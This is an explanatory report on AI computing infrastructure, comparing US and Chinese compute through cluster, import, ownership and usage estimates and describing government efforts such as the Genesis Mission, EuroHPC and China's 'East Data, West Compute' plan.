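# High-performance computing and cloud security in the national competition over AI

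## Supercomputers, clouds and why AI depends on them

High-performance computing (HPC) connects many processors with fast links so that they can work on one problem together. Weather services, weapons laboratories and oil companies have relied on it for decades. AI developers need it because training a modern model takes far more computation than any single chip can handle. Many of them do not own the machines they use. According to the research group Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, which own data centres and sell the use of them over a network. The largest of these companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Younger firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

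Computing power for AI, or compute, is now a matter of national policy. The United States restricts exports of the best AI chips to China. Since November 2026, it has also required a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

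### From one chip to a cluster

A neural network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, its weights. Running it consists almost entirely of multiplying tables of weights by tables of data and adding up the results. An AI chip is a processor built for this matrix arithmetic. The best known is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which has 80 gigabytes of memory and, by Nvidia's specifications, can move 3.35 terabytes per second between that memory and its arithmetic circuits.

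The largest AI models do not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts the largest reported models at around a trillion parameters (roughly, weights), though several leading developers no longer report the figure. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, the memory of twelve and a half H100s, before counting the data being processed. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, which must continually pass intermediate results to one another. While a chip waits for those results, it draws power but computes nothing.

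The links between chips matter as much as the chips. Inside a server, which usually holds eight H100s, Nvidia's NVLink connection carries 900 gigabytes a second to and from each chip, against 128 for the standard PCIe connection. Data travels between servers over a slower network, commonly InfiniBand, so engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the server. For training, many groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, all the groups average their corrections before any of them continues, so one slow link can hold up the whole machine.

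The result is a cluster, and clusters have grown very large. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled a dataset of about 500 such systems and found that the speed of the leading ones had doubled every nine months since 2019. About half of the growth came from more chips and half from better ones. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. It had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of that year, Colossus and its successor, also in Memphis, together had the computing power of about 550,000 H100s.

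### Scientific supercomputers and AI clusters

The TOP500, the traditional ranking of supercomputers, is updated twice a year and compares how fast machines solve a huge system of linear equations. The test requires 64-bit arithmetic, in which each number carries about sixteen significant digits. Simulations of the climate or of a nuclear warhead need that precision because rounding errors accumulate over their many steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, so designers of AI chips devote most of the circuitry to 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs at most 67 trillion operations a second at 64 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, some thirty times as many.

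A supercomputer can lead in high-precision calculation and trail when lower precision is allowed. In June 2026 a Chinese system called LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, took first place in the TOP500 ranking with 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is a billion billion operations a second), and it kept first place in November. It runs on Chinese-designed general-purpose processors without AI accelerators. On a companion test that allows lower precision, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 7.92 exaflop/s, 3.6 times its main score. El Capitan, the American weapons-laboratory machine that LineShine displaced, reached 16.7 exaflop/s, 9.2 times its main score. The companion test also consists of solving linear equations, so it is only a rough guide to how either machine would train an AI model.

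Supercomputers and AI clusters also differ in who owns them. Of the ten fastest machines TOP500 (2026) lists, seven belong to public laboratories and computing centres and two to the Italian energy company Eni. Only one, Microsoft's Eagle, is a cloud system. Companies own most AI clusters. Pilz and colleagues estimate that industry's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but industry's share has almost certainly grown.

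Owners enter the TOP500 voluntarily, and the biggest AI clusters are not on it. In March 2025, Colossus had a theoretical peak of about 13 exaflop/s even at 64-bit precision (200,000 chips at 67 trillion operations per second each), nearly five times LineShine's theoretical peak of 2.7 exaflop/s. China's first place on the list therefore does not show that it leads in AI computing.

### Training and inference

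Training produces a model's weights. The chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure its errors, adjust every weight slightly and repeat, for more than a hundred days in the longest runs. Because the chips must constantly average their corrections, training favours one large, tightly linked cluster in one place, and Pilz and colleagues accordingly define an AI supercomputer as a system on a single contiguous campus. They also expect that electricity shortages may push companies to spread a run over several sites. No user is waiting for an answer during training, so a developer can train wherever power, land and chips are available, including in another country.

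Inference means running a finished model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips must read the weights again for every token. If a model has 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each on a single H100, reading those 70 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes a second takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, two operations per weight, takes about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the weights serves them all, but every open conversation needs its own memory.

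Inference performance therefore depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100 but more and faster memory, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, attributes its superior inference performance to that memory. Inference can also be spread across many sites, because one copy of a model may need only one server or a few. An operator can place copies in many cities, close to users, and add more as demand rises. Training and inference now overlap somewhat, since developers also train models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts, and producing those attempts is inference.

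### What a cloud customer rents

Even AI developers with large clusters of their own take part in the rental market. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of the first Colossus and part of the second to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. The layer of service determines what a customer gets.

At the lowest layer the customer rents bare machines. The provider owns the building, the chips and the network, controls who can touch them and can switch them off. The customer installs the software, from the operating system up, and brings the data and the weights. A provider in this position knows who pays, how many chips they have and how much power and network traffic they use. It does not ordinarily know what they are computing. Often the customer gets a virtual machine instead, a software imitation of a computer, and the provider then also controls the program that divides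 the real machine among its tenants, as cloud customers are called. (An H100 can serve up to seven at once, and keeping them apart is a security problem in its own right.)

In a managed cluster, the provider also sets up the links between servers, schedules jobs, runs the storage and replaces failed chips, which it must do constantly in a cluster of many thousands. The customer still chooses the code, the data and the model. But the provider now sees each job, how many chips it uses and how long it runs, which is often enough to tell a large training run from a website.

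Access to a finished model is the highest layer. The customer sends text or images through an interface (API) and receives the output, but controls little beyond the request and a few settings. The provider holds the weights, can record inputs and outputs, and can refuse a request or close an account. Stanford HAI counts 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as released through an API, more than by any other method. Two companies may share the provider's role. Epoch AI notes that when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, OpenAI takes part of the revenue but does not control the computers.

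A cloud provider knows more about its customer with each added layer of service. This is a problem for any government that wants cloud companies to watch for misuse, because a foreign developer that wants to train its own model will rent bare machines or a managed cluster, where the provider sees least.

### Counting compute

A common measure of computing capacity in the policy debate is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would match the peak calculating speed of a given mix of chips. A chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The number running by then is less certain. It would be about 16 million if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six.

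US export law uses total processing performance (TPP), which applies to a single chip. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is just the speed printed on a data sheet. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers.

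For the H100 one can build the figure from the hardware up, as the supercomputing specialist Lockwood does in *peak FLOPS*. The chip has 528 matrix units, called tensor cores. At 16 bits each performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle, which makes 540,672 for the whole chip, and at 1.83 billion cycles a second the total is 989.4 trillion operations a second. At 8 bits the speed doubles. The peak speeds that Lockwood lists give these values:

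| Precision | Peak dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 66.9 | 64 | 4,282 |
| 16-bit | 989.4 | 16 | 15,830 |
| 8-bit | 1,978.9 | 8 | 15,831 |

The rule takes the highest value, so an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The rule set its main licence threshold at 4,800.

Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations a second for 8-bit work, which would make the TPP about 31,700. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page for users of its cluster, explains that values marked with an asterisk, as this one is, assume sparsity, meaning that two of every four weights are zero and the chip skips them. Without sparsity, the speed is half. The export rule counts only dense arithmetic, so the TPP is about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which covers a short-lived American plan for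 national chip quotas, supports this figure by equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each.

Both measures count only peak arithmetic. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP and count as one H100e each, although the H200 is better for inference. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, has partly acknowledged this gap. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of some sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Applicants must also report memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth.

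Both measures also leave out the interconnect between servers. Ten thousand H100s count the same whether they are in one cluster or scattered over a hundred offices, but only the cluster is much use for training a large model. The measures leave out software as well. Nvidia cites tests from April 2026 in which an H100 produced a million tokens for about 9 cents and its newer B200 for about 2 cents. But the two chips ran different inference programs, so the tests don't show how much of the gain came from the chip and how much from the code. H100e therefore overstates the usable capacity of chips with weak software or slow links.

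### Why governments treat compute as a lever

Computing hardware is easier for a state to control than the other ingredients of AI. Researchers move, and data and published methods cross borders easily, but chips are physical objects that customs officers can count. A large cluster costs billions of dollars and needs a power supply that is difficult to hide. Above all, few firms make the hardware. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. A government with influence over a few companies can therefore affect who gets to build advanced AI anywhere.

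The argument is sound but has limits. Compute is only a proxy for capability. Stanford HAI describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. That comparison doesn't cover every benchmark, and parameter count is not a direct measure of compute. Controls also affect much more than their target, since the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of the rest went to uses like recommending posts and videos. Once a model is trained, anyone who copies its weights needs only enough hardware to run it. Supply may also become less concentrated, since Huawei's share of world compute is small but growing.

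A chip's location does not determine who uses it, and this is the limitation that matters most for cloud computing. Pilz and colleagues give this warning about their own national figures because many of the systems they count are open to customers in other countries. An engineer in Shenzhen can log in to H100s abroad even if customs officers stop a shipment of the chips to Shenzhen.

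## How much computing power each country has

Nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. China's share is somewhere between 5% and 15%, depending on whether one counts chips by where they stand, who owns them or who uses them. A chip can stand in Malaysia, belong to an American company and train a model for a Chinese one. Most of the available figures come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate datasets for clusters, imports and owners. For use, the newsletter ChinaTalk attempted a count in April 2026, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

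| Basis of the count | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, by location (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips, by the country where they ended up (Epoch AI) | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Chips, by owner (Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | just over 5% |
| Chips that Chinese users can reach (ChinaTalk) | April 2026 | no estimate | about 14% |

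Published ratios of US to Chinese compute also differ. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts US compute at roughly seven times China's, and the import figures give the same ratio. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one. The ratio works out to five to one from the cluster data and at least twelve to one from the ownership data.

### Where the chips stand

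Pilz and colleagues began the cluster dataset, which Epoch AI now maintains. Researchers search company announcements and news reports for large systems, then record each one's chips, owner, location and power supply, and how certain they are of the entry. Companies often leave out some of these details. For a site that OpenAI and Microsoft plan in Atlanta, the researchers estimated about 300,000 chips from the site's 700 megawatts of power, and had to assume the model of chip.

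The dataset covers only a tenth to a fifth of world capacity because this method finds only what companies choose to publicise. Pilz and colleagues still believe its distribution is broadly representative. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, advise reading the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. That advice applies to the amount of Chinese compute, but China's 15% share could be too high or too low, since the dataset is also missing most American capacity.

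Epoch AI's newer import dataset doesn't depend on publicity. It shows that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and some 18% everywhere else. Epoch released this result in October 2026 and repeats it in *Geopolitics of AI*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records can show where they go next. Chips made in China for Chinese buyers cross no border, and for those Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists domestic production data as the source.

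Customs declarations give a value and a broad product category but seldom a chip model, so analysts have to assume prices to convert dollars into computing speed. Declarations can also be false. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, enough to change China's share noticeably if the records miss them.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their total performance. Its ratio of performance share to chip share is 0.56 (10 divided by 18), compared with 1.10 (90 divided by 82) for the rest of the world. The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the gap to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls.

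The American share is also rising, reaching 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so recent purchases soon outweigh older ones in any running total. Europe's share has fallen. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes that Europe now has roughly 5% of world compute, down from the 6 to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Germany, France and Japan, long prominent in scientific supercomputing, account for little of the compute in the cluster data.

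### Who owns them

To work out who owns the world's AI chips, Epoch AI starts with its estimates of chip sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It then divides those chips among buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of the largest data centres (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). It weights each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to that of an Nvidia H100.

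Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, mostly in chips of its own design called TPUs. All but Meta are major cloud companies that rent out part of their compute. The share of compute that went to the United States, 72%, is similar only by coincidence, because these companies also run data centres abroad and other American companies, such as xAI and CoreWeave, own large clusters at home.

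Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100e, or about 1 million, and their share had been falling. The uncertainty about how much the large owners have can exceed that amount. For example, Epoch's confidence interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. An error of that size about Google would still leave China a small owner, but a change of half a percentage point in China's share is too small to tell us much.

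The Chinese figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese designers and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks chip ownership, not usage.

Europe 2031 calculates from the same ownership data that China has 11.5% of world compute measured in gigawatts but around 5% measured in H100e, and attributes the difference to Chinese hardware being less power-efficient. These shares imply that China's chips do about 40% as much computing per watt as the rest of the world's. China gets 5% of the computing from 11.5% of the power, a ratio of 0.43, while other countries get 95% from 88.5%, a ratio of 1.07. The slowed-down chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market probably contribute to the gap, because limiting a chip's speed does not reduce its power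 draw proportionally.

Grid planners need figures in gigawatts, which is partly why Europe 2031 prefers them. Shares in H100e are better for comparing how much AI two countries can train, and China's 11% share by power overstates its position.

### What Chinese users can reach

It is harder to estimate how much compute Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would give a figure. ChinaTalk instead estimated the supply by adding up foreign chips that China bought legally, chips from Chinese designers, smuggled chips, and chips abroad that Chinese customers can rent. The total came to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The last column of the table shows the running total as a share of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates for the world.

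| Category | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Running total as a share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2.3% |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 9.1% |
| Chips for rent abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 14.2% |

Legal purchases are the most certain part of the estimate, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings reveal much about their sales to China. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules of October 2023. Each H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so together they equal only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. China's capacity to run models is therefore larger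 than its H100e total suggests.

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed compute, and nine smaller firms, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, supply the rest. Company reports make the number of chips fairly easy to estimate. The chips' performance in practice is less certain, because the conversion from chip counts to computing power assumes their advertised speeds are accurate.

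Smuggling and renting leave no such accounts, so most of the smuggling estimate and all of the rental estimate come from Monte Carlo simulations. These assign a range of plausible values to each unknown, draw from the ranges many thousands of times and calculate the spread of the totals. The results are only as reliable as the ranges. News of a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China led to an increase in the lower bound for smuggling, which raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The rental estimate, the largest of the four, includes a multiplier for arrangements that nobody has discovered yet.

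ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. That reason is weak, because the heavy traffic in training stays inside the cluster. A reader who made this objection in the article's comments suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. A better reason for caution is that the million H100e are spread over many sites and providers. Other customers can rent some of them too, so the 2.8 million includes computing power that Chinese companies could use but don't have to themselves.

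The running total accounts for much of the difference between the rival percentages. Legal purchases and Huawei's chips come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of the world total, close to the "just over 5%" in Epoch AI's ownership data, which cover the same sources. Adding smuggled chips and those from smaller designers raises China's share to 9.1%, near the import dataset's 10%. Rented chips raise it to 14%. The match with Epoch AI's data is not independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI. The match with the import dataset is looser, since the import data run into 2026.

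Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, provided a more independent check by estimating how much compute China would need to train and serve the models it has. The two writers compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at roughly 2.8 million. Their agreement is some evidence for the figure, since results as far apart as 1 million and 8 million would have meant that at least one method was badly wrong. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident of the number only to within an order of magnitude and would be "shocked" if it were accurate far beyond that.

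The ends of the stated range are almost exactly the sum of the four low values (1.75 million) and the sum of the four high values (4.82 million). This is odd because if the errors were unrelated, all four would rarely be extreme in the same direction, and a true 90% range would be narrower. On the other hand, a simulated range doesn't account for mistakes in the simulation's own assumptions. The world total is also uncertain. Stanford HAI estimates it at 17.1 million H100e, which would raise China's share from 14% to about 16%.

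### Converting the Chinese government's figure

A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article wrote that China's AI compute had reached 1,590,000 petaflop/s by the end of 2025, citing a speech on the website of the National Data Administration, a Chinese government agency. A petaflop/s is a million billion operations a second. The total equals 1,590 exaflop/s, more than 700 times LineShine's score in the TOP500.

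The comment does not give the precision of the arithmetic, and without it the figure could mean almost anything. To convert, one divides by the H100's peak speed at the same precision:

| Assumed precision | H100 peak speed (petaflop/s) | Chinese total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.0669 | 23.8 million |
| 16-bit | 0.9894 | 1.61 million |
| 8-bit | 1.9789 | 0.80 million |

The 64-bit reading is impossible because it would give China more AI compute than manufacturers had sold worldwide. The 32-bit reading fails for the same reason, since the H100's ordinary 32-bit speed is about the same as its 64-bit speed. The 8-bit reading is too low, because it falls below even the sum of ChinaTalk's lowest values for each kind of chip inside China, 1.15 million H100e. At 16 bits, the official figure falls between ChinaTalk's central estimate without smuggled chips (1.37 million) and its estimate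 with them (1.82 million).

The official total thus most likely measures 16-bit performance, which would make it equal to about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the world's compute. This inference relies on ChinaTalk's estimates, so the close match between the two isn't evidence that those estimates are right. It also assumes that the government counted roughly the same things as ChinaTalk, but officials may have left out chips still in warehouses or included older processors that ChinaTalk ignores. The official total presumably excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, since it is a figure for the country's own capacity.

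### Why the TOP500 no longer measures AI strength

For decades, the TOP500 was the obvious way to compare countries' computing power. On the November 2026 list, the United States has 163 systems and China has 18, which puts China seventh, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). But China also has the fastest machine, LineShine, which supplies 11% of the combined performance of all 500 systems. A reader could therefore use the same list to argue that China ranks first or seventh.

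The low Chinese count reflects a lack of submissions more than a lack of machines. In 2019 China had more than 200 systems on the list, and its operators have since entered few new ones. LineShine, which TOP500 called a "previously unlisted system", entered the list in first place in June 2026 and became the first Chinese leader since 2017. It is impossible to tell from the list how many other Chinese machines are missing.

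LineShine's lead also depends on using the 64-bit test, since it comes fourth, behind three American machines, on the companion test at lower precision. LineShine lacks AI accelerators partly because of export controls. *全CPU架构，中国超算"灵晟"蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen centre could not get American GPUs.

The list omits the biggest private clusters, which hold most of America's computing power. The first Colossus alone has a 64-bit peak of about 13 exaflop/s. If it ran the test as efficiently as LineShine, which reaches 80% of its peak, it would score more than half the 19.57 exaflop/s total for all 500 listed systems.

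The gap is widening. Only 27 systems on the November TOP500 list were new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, and total performance rose by only 4.4% in six months. The highest-ranked new system, a South Korean machine in twelfth place, scored 342.6 petaflop/s, roughly the 64-bit peak of 5,100 H100s. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the slowdown to AI data centres, which are taking the new hardware. According to 翁, the TOP500's organisers also say that growth has moved to what they call AI factories.

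## How governments build computing capacity

Private companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a government that wants more of it must buy machines or persuade someone else to build them on its territory. It can pay for public supercomputers, subsidise chipmakers, offer land and electricity, guarantee demand, or negotiate with Washington for chips. The choice depends largely on what the country lacks. The United States has the chips but struggles to find sites and power for them. China builds data centres quickly but can't get enough good chips to fill them. The Gulf states have energy and money but must import all their processors.

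### Public supercomputers in the United States

The US Department of Energy has bought supercomputers for its national laboratories for decades. Since November 2025 it has also led the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order. The mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). At Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee, the programme includes two supercomputers, a shared science cloud and automated laboratories (ORNL, *The Genesis Mission*).

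Lux, the first of the new supercomputers, took longer than planned. The Department of Energy (2025) announced it in October 2025 and expected to deploy it in early 2026. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* reports that it was still under construction in July, and Amir's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reports that it did not open until November. Lux entered the TOP500 in fourteenth place, with less than a sixth of LineShine's speed on the list's benchmark test, although its AMD chips do most of their work at lower precision than the test uses.

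AMD is paying part of the cost of Lux, according to OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that operates the supercomputer and describes the company as a co-investor. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, puts the deal for Lux and its larger successor, Discovery, at $1 billion. Discovery is due in 2028. Lockwood describes Lux as an Oracle "dedicated region", a section of Oracle's cloud inside the customer's own building, which makes it a public supercomputer that partly resembles a rented one.

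The Department of Energy's biggest plans involve Nvidia and Oracle. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two systems for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois: Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and delivery expected in 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000. Lockwood finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice or where it will stand, so it is too early to count it as capacity. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, plans two systems at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2026). The National Science Foundation funded Horizon, a system in Texas that opened to early users in November (Yarbrough, 2026).

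*DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) cites a White House official who puts federal commitments to Genesis at more than $5 billion. The programme also funds research, including $159 million in second-phase project awards reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). Gil, the under secretary who leads the programme, disputes reports that his office has diverted other research funds to it. If those reports are right, the programme adds less to American science than its budget suggests.

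Technology companies have contributed another $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Burt reports that Microsoft's share is $60 million, including $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years. Credits give researchers time on chips that the companies already own, so they widen access to American compute without adding much to the total.

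### EuroHPC and the planned gigafactories

The European Union buys supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body in which the EU and participating states pool their money. One recent order, for LUMI-AI in Finland, is worth €387.8 million, and the machine should start operating in 2027 (Rißka, *LUMI AI Factory*). The lead contractor is Bull, which the French government recently renationalised (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). But all the processors and AI chips, the most important parts, come from AMD, so Europe still depends on an American company. AMD is also supplying France's next large machine, Alice Recoque.

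LUMI-AI belongs to a network of "AI factories", publicly funded centres that combine AI supercomputers with data and technical help. The gigafactories would be much larger. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them, and later spoke of up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Private investors are to share the cost.

Europe 2031 forecasts that European AI data centres, public and private, will reach about 2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. Global AI data centre capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The 2031 forecast assumes that companies and governments will build most of what they have announced, which is generous, but it leaves out projects that have not been announced yet.

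Chipmakers already produce at close to full capacity, as Europe 2031 points out, so new data centres in Europe would take chips from other buyers rather than add to the world's compute. Subsidies can change where chips go long before they increase supply. In the paper's more ambitious scenario, Europe triples its share of compute to 15% by 2031, and the American share falls by about nine percentage points.

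### Land, power and permits

The American government has supported private data centres mainly by trying to speed up their construction. An executive order of July 2025, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", directed agencies to shorten reviews of large projects and make federal land available. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites for data centres and power plants: Oak Ridge, Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

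Federal efforts to speed up data center construction have disappointed the industry. Allsup (2026), in *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, reports that developers face a more fragmented process than ever. One reason is that the federal government controls only part of it. Local governments decide on zoning, state regulators oversee utilities, and grid operators manage the connection queue. A developer building on federal land may avoid a zoning dispute but still needs a grid connection.

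China's central government has more say over where data centres go. In February 2022 it launched "East Data, West Compute", a plan to move computing from the crowded east to western regions with cheap land, cool air and plentiful renewable power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) places the plan in a line of state projects that moved water, electricity and gas across the country. The plan has eight coordinating hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Three of the hubs are in the east, around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, because computing that needs an immediate response has to stay near its users.

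Direct investment in the hubs passed 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by June 2024. Central government funds and very long-term treasury bonds pay for the national data infrastructure. The three state telecom operators and private companies such as Huawei are among the largest investors. The eventual aim is a single national network that sends each job to whichever data centre has room for it. Officials want pilot tests in 2026 and the main infrastructure complete by 2029.

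China's official capacity figures are hard to use. The country reported 268 exaflop/s at 32-bit precision in September 2024, against a target of 300 for 2025. Dividing the reported figure by the H100's ordinary 32-bit speed gives 4 million H100e, well above ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for all the computing capacity Chinese users could access in April 2026. The official total must include much more than AI chips, such as ordinary servers, or use a different conversion. Local targets can be even stranger. The Zhongwei cluster in Ningxia aims for 800 exaflop/s at 16-bit precision by 2027, which is about 810,000 H100e, nearly as much as Huawei will make in 2026. Hanso thinks the target looks unfeasible.

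### Why the western data centres stood half empty

In May 2025 a Beijing telecommunications association reported that clusters at Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei were using only 34 to 41% of their racks. An earlier government plan had set a national target of 60%. Many western sites in China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project stored data instead of computing with it, and analysts nicknamed the project "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

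Network costs explain part of this. A private line carrying one gigabit a second costs about 160,000 yuan a month and can account for 75% of the total cost of a computing task, so cheap electricity at a distant data centre does little to help the customer. At that speed, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would take three months to arrive. Routes are also often indirect. Data from Qingyang, for example, travels west to Lanzhou, then southeast to Xi'an, before heading towards the east coast.

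Incompatible equipment is another obstacle. Companies built the data centres at different times with different chips and operating systems, so a national scheduler may find free machines that can't run a customer's program. For example, a job written for AI chips may reach a cluster that has only general-purpose processors.

The incentives were also poor, because local officials and developers could profit from construction subsidies whether or not anyone needed the computing. Hanso compares the outcome with overbuilding in Chinese real estate. The original scheme largely assumed there would be demand, but Zhongwei has since changed its rules so that builders receive the subsidy only once they have found clients and installed the equipment.

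These occupancy figures are more than a year old, and rates vary between clusters. Epoch AI cites a rate of about 76% for the Horinger area in Inner Mongolia, which is much closer to Beijing than Qingyang or Zhongwei. Occupancy probably depends both on distance and on whether a cluster has a large owner with its own work to run there.

### Subsidised chips and the shortage of memory

Data centres depend on advanced chips, and China supports its chip industry with investment funds, subsidies and pressure on Chinese companies to buy domestic products. This support covers losses from defective chips, which raise the cost of each working one. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fewer than half of the advanced chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

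Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In computing power, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at most using the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. If Huawei still accounts for at least three-quarters of Chinese-designed computing power, as in ChinaTalk's estimate, Huawei and the other Chinese designers together will produce at most 1.2 million H100 equivalents, about 5% of Nvidia's output.

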